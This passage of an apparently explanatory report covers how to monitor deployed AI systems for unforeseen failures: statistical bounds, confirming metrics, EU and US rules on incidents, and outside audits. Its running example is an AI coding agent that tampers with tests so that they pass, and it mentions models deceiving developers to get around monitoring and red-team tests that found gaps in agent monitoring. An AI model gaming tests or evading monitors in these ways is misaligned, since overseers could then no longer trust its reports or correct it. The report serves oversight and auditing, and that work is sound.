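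Whether *failures of this kind are rare* also depends on the runs that the monitor did not flag, so the share of all runs that involve tampering may be higher than 0.3%. Suppose reviewers read 500 of those 99,200 runs and find tampering in two. This suggests about 400 more cases, which would raise the share to 0.7% and mean that the monitor misses more than half of the tampering. The estimate is rough, since two cases in 500 are compatible with anything from about 50 to 1,400 cases among the unflagged runs, but without the sample the board would have no estimate.

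The claim that *no serious failures are occurring* covers every kind of serious failure, including those unrelated to tests, so a single metric is almost no evidence for it. To support the claim, the company would have to define "serious", show that its records cover the places where serious harm could occur, and test its whole set of monitors on failures that other people chose. It could then set an upper bound on how common serious failures are, but only for those that leave a trace in the records.

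Most current monitoring provides evidence for only the weakest of these claims. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and finds that monitoring depends heavily on indirect measures, so it is better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they do harm. The review lists detecting previously unseen failures as an open problem.

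They also looked for evidence that monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled one, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. Only three of the 45 are academic publications. Most of the others are websites for monitoring tools, which rarely contain formal evaluations, so the figure is a better measure of what buyers can find out than of the quality of research. Some of these websites report how many teams use a tool or how many model outputs it has processed, which is evidence that the tool is popular but not that it detects failures.

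### From exploration to confirmation

A newly discovered metric is a hypothesis, because the company cannot confirm a pattern with the same data it searched to find it.

To confirm a metric, the company first *freezes* it by writing down the exact rule and threshold and, if an LLM judge computes the metric, the judge's version and instructions. It also writes down what result would count against the hypothesis. It collects new data only after these steps. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking thresholds on data from a later period, since the system and its use may have changed.

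Testing on fresh data removes most chance findings, but not all. If 20 of 400 irrelevant metrics look promising by chance, and the company tests those 20 on fresh data at the usual 5% level, about one will pass. An overseer therefore needs to know how many metrics entered each stage, as well as which ones passed. A Bonferroni correction in the second stage, which would test each of the 20 metrics at the 0.25% level, would make a false confirmation unlikely.

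The company also has to show that the metric measures what it is named for, which researchers call *construct validity*. To test this, reviewers can label a mix of runs as tampering or not without seeing the metric's values. In the example, only 40% of the flagged runs involved tampering, so "test edits after a failure" would be a more accurate name. The name matters because the metric can change while tampering stays the same. If customers upload projects with more outdated tests, the agent will make more legitimate edits and the reported "tampering" will rise. The company should repeat the labelling from time to time to catch such changes.

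The strongest way to confirm a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears, as it largely did when Commit0's maintainers removed the project history. Suppose the company suspects an instruction telling the agent to make every test pass. It removes the instruction from a randomly chosen half of the next 20,000 runs. The monitor flags 80 runs with the instruction and 15 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With only 500 runs in each half, it would have flagged about four and one, which would be very weak evidence. The company chooses the runs at random because, if it removed the instruction from every run starting on a Monday, easier tasks that week could also explain the drop.

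Even with this result, the agent might still cheat without the instruction, but in a way that the metric does not capture, such as writing code that works only for the tests. Reviewers should therefore read random runs from both halves. Some causes are also impractical to remove. A company can delete an instruction in a minute, but it would have to train a new model to find out whether a particular set of training data caused a behaviour.

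### How much silence proves

Overseers often hear that a review found nothing. What this proves depends on how many cases the reviewers read and how they chose them.

Suppose a share p of all runs fail, and reviewers read n runs chosen at random. The probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this probability is below 5%, a review with no failures would be surprising. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

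p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, reviewers would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. The table applies it to the service with a million sessions a day.

| Sessions reviewed, no failures found | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that remain possible |
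|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 sessions, there could still be as many as 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to read 300,000 sessions. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. Random review therefore works well for ruling out common failures but very poorly for ruling out rare disasters.

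The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only a share r of them, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / (r n)

With 3,000 sessions and an r of 50%, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If reviewers would never recognise a kind of failure, r is zero and the review puts no limit on how often it occurs. A company can estimate r by planting known failures among the sessions, but it learns little from this about failures that nobody has described. An LLM judge has the same limitation. It can read 300,000 sessions cheaply, but it will always miss a kind of misbehaviour that it classifies as routine.

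The bound also requires a random sample of independent cases, drawn from the period and the version of the system that the claim is about. Suppose the 3,000 sessions come from 30 customers, and a fault in a customer's settings would affect all of that customer's sessions. For this kind of fault, the reviewers have effectively examined only 30 cases, so the bound is 10%.

### How complete a list of failures is

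After investigating many incidents, a company may believe that it has seen most of the ways in which its system can fail. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, offers a check on this belief. It estimates the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of incidents so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a company has recorded 500 incidents, and 15 kinds have occurred only once, the estimate is 15/500, or 3%.

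This works because an incident picked at random from the 500 is of a new kind, relative to the other 499, only if none of them is like it. That is true of 15 of the 500. If the next incident comes from the same process, it should be about as likely to be of a new kind as the one picked at random.

A new version of the system can break that assumption, because it may fail in ways the old one never did. Incidents may also be related. If one software bug causes 40 similar incidents in a day, they raise N without revealing much about what else could go wrong, so the estimate is too low.

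The estimate also depends on how people sort incidents into kinds. If analysts divided the same 500 incidents more finely, so that 60 kinds had one incident each, the estimate would be 12%. A company that wants to look thorough could lower the estimate by using broad categories. An overseer should therefore ask for the categories along with the estimate, and ideally have someone else re-sort a sample of the incidents.

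Most importantly, the estimate covers only incidents that somebody notices and records. Failures that nobody notices count towards neither N nor N₁. Public incident databases have a similar problem. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, and one participant in their workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. An estimate based on such a database would describe the next newsworthy incident. It also would not measure severity, so the 3% could include the worst failure yet.

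### What laws and official guidance require

Regulators could require companies to look for failures that nobody has described. Among the main current laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this in its rules for *high-risk* systems, which include those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products.

The text of the Act reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* defines *post-market monitoring* broadly, as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The amended text of Article 72 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to collect and analyse relevant performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. Providers must be able to use the data to evaluate whether the system still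 complies with the Act's requirements.

One of those requirements is risk management under Article 9. The provider must analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and must also use its monitoring data to evaluate other risks that might arise. It therefore cannot ignore a new risk that appears in its data, but neither article specifies how to look for one. A provider that monitored only a list of known failures could argue that it had done enough.

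An amendment adopted in July 2026 dropped the planned mandatory template for monitoring plans. The European Commission will instead publish voluntary guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That guidance could ask providers to describe how they search for unforeseen failures.

It is also unclear when the monitoring duty takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But the official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the sections that define high-risk systems and set out their requirements, and the articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance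 monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats those articles as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. If that is right, providers of those systems must already monitor compliance with requirements that will not apply to them until August 2028.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a provider never has to report a failure that nobody notices.

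Under the article, a provider also must not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong. A provider that wants to test a suspected cause by removing it should therefore inform the authorities first, or experiment on a copy.

Three US states have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law lists four types of critical safety incident. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report a newly discovered failure as an incident if it fits none of the four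 types, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will also require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The main duties in all three states concern published frameworks and defined incidents, not a search for unforeseen failures. Illinois's audits could include such a search if auditors do more than check whether a developer followed its own framework.

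The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the clearest request for a search in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which asks organisations to have the methods, staff and documents they need to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emerging risks. But the framework is voluntary, and the later NIST report by Rao and colleagues documents problems with monitoring without setting requirements. Participants in the workshops behind that report said they had no standards for judging their monitoring. A regulator that demanded a search today would therefore also have to decide what counts as an adequate one.

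### Relying on the developer's own metrics

Developers are in the best position to discover metrics. They hold the records, know what each system is for and can change the system to test a suspected cause. Anthropic searched its internal transcripts after the incidents of 2026, and could start at once because it already had them. An overseer that ignored developers' metrics would lose most of the available evidence about unforeseen failures.

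The obvious danger is selective reporting. Suppose a company tracks 20 metrics of misbehaviour, and none of the underlying behaviours has changed since last year. Random variation will make about half fall. The company could truthfully report about ten improvements and leave out the rest. It might not intend to mislead, since staff may believe the metrics that rose were badly designed.

An overseer can prevent this by asking the company to register its metrics before each reporting period and then report all of them. If the company drops a metric, it should explain why and publish the last values. This makes it harder to hide bad news about known problems, but it can also discourage the company from looking for new metrics, because it must report every one it registers. The overseer could reduce this problem by letting companies explore privately and requiring registration only when they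 want to use a metric as evidence. Companies would still have to report serious failures they found while exploring.

Privacy limits what outsiders can check. To confirm that flagged runs were failures, someone has to read them, and the runs may contain medical details or a customer's trade secrets. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Reporting only totals protects users, but nobody can tell from a total whether the cases were classified correctly. Removing names may not be enough either, because the times and details in an incident report can help identify a user. One solution is for auditors to read the records on the company's own systems and take away only their conclusions. Readers of the audit then have to trust the auditors, which is easier than trusting a company to assess itself.

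An auditor does not need to see users' conversations to check how the company chose its metrics, how many it tried and whether it froze them before collecting new data, so privacy does not justify refusing these checks.

A metric should also be *reproducible*, meaning that another team can get the same result from the same records. This is difficult when a language model judge computes the metric, because the model may give different answers to the same question and its provider may withdraw it. The company should therefore keep the records, the judge's instructions and all its verdicts, and report how much the result varies when it runs the judge again on the same records. If the judge is no longer available, the company can run a new one on the old records to measure how much the change affects the result.

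Reproducing a number only confirms the calculation. If the metric flags legitimate edits as tampering, a second team using the same rule will get the same false positives. A stronger check is to give outsiders the records without the metric and ask them to look for problems. If they find the same failure by a different method, it is unlikely to be a product of the company's choices. They may also find a failure the company missed.

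How much outsiders can find depends on their access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test with deep access that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

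Tests like these usually depend on the developer's consent, but the AI Act gives authorities some power to require access. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, national authorities can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can see its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

The EU's AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises, which include many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. The power to make companies keep data is especially useful for failures nobody has described yet, because an auditor who later thinks of a better metric can apply it only to records that still exist.

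Auditors who want to show that a failure is rare should draw the sample themselves from a complete list of runs. If the company selects the 3,000 runs, the 0.1% bound no longer applies, however carefully the auditors read them.
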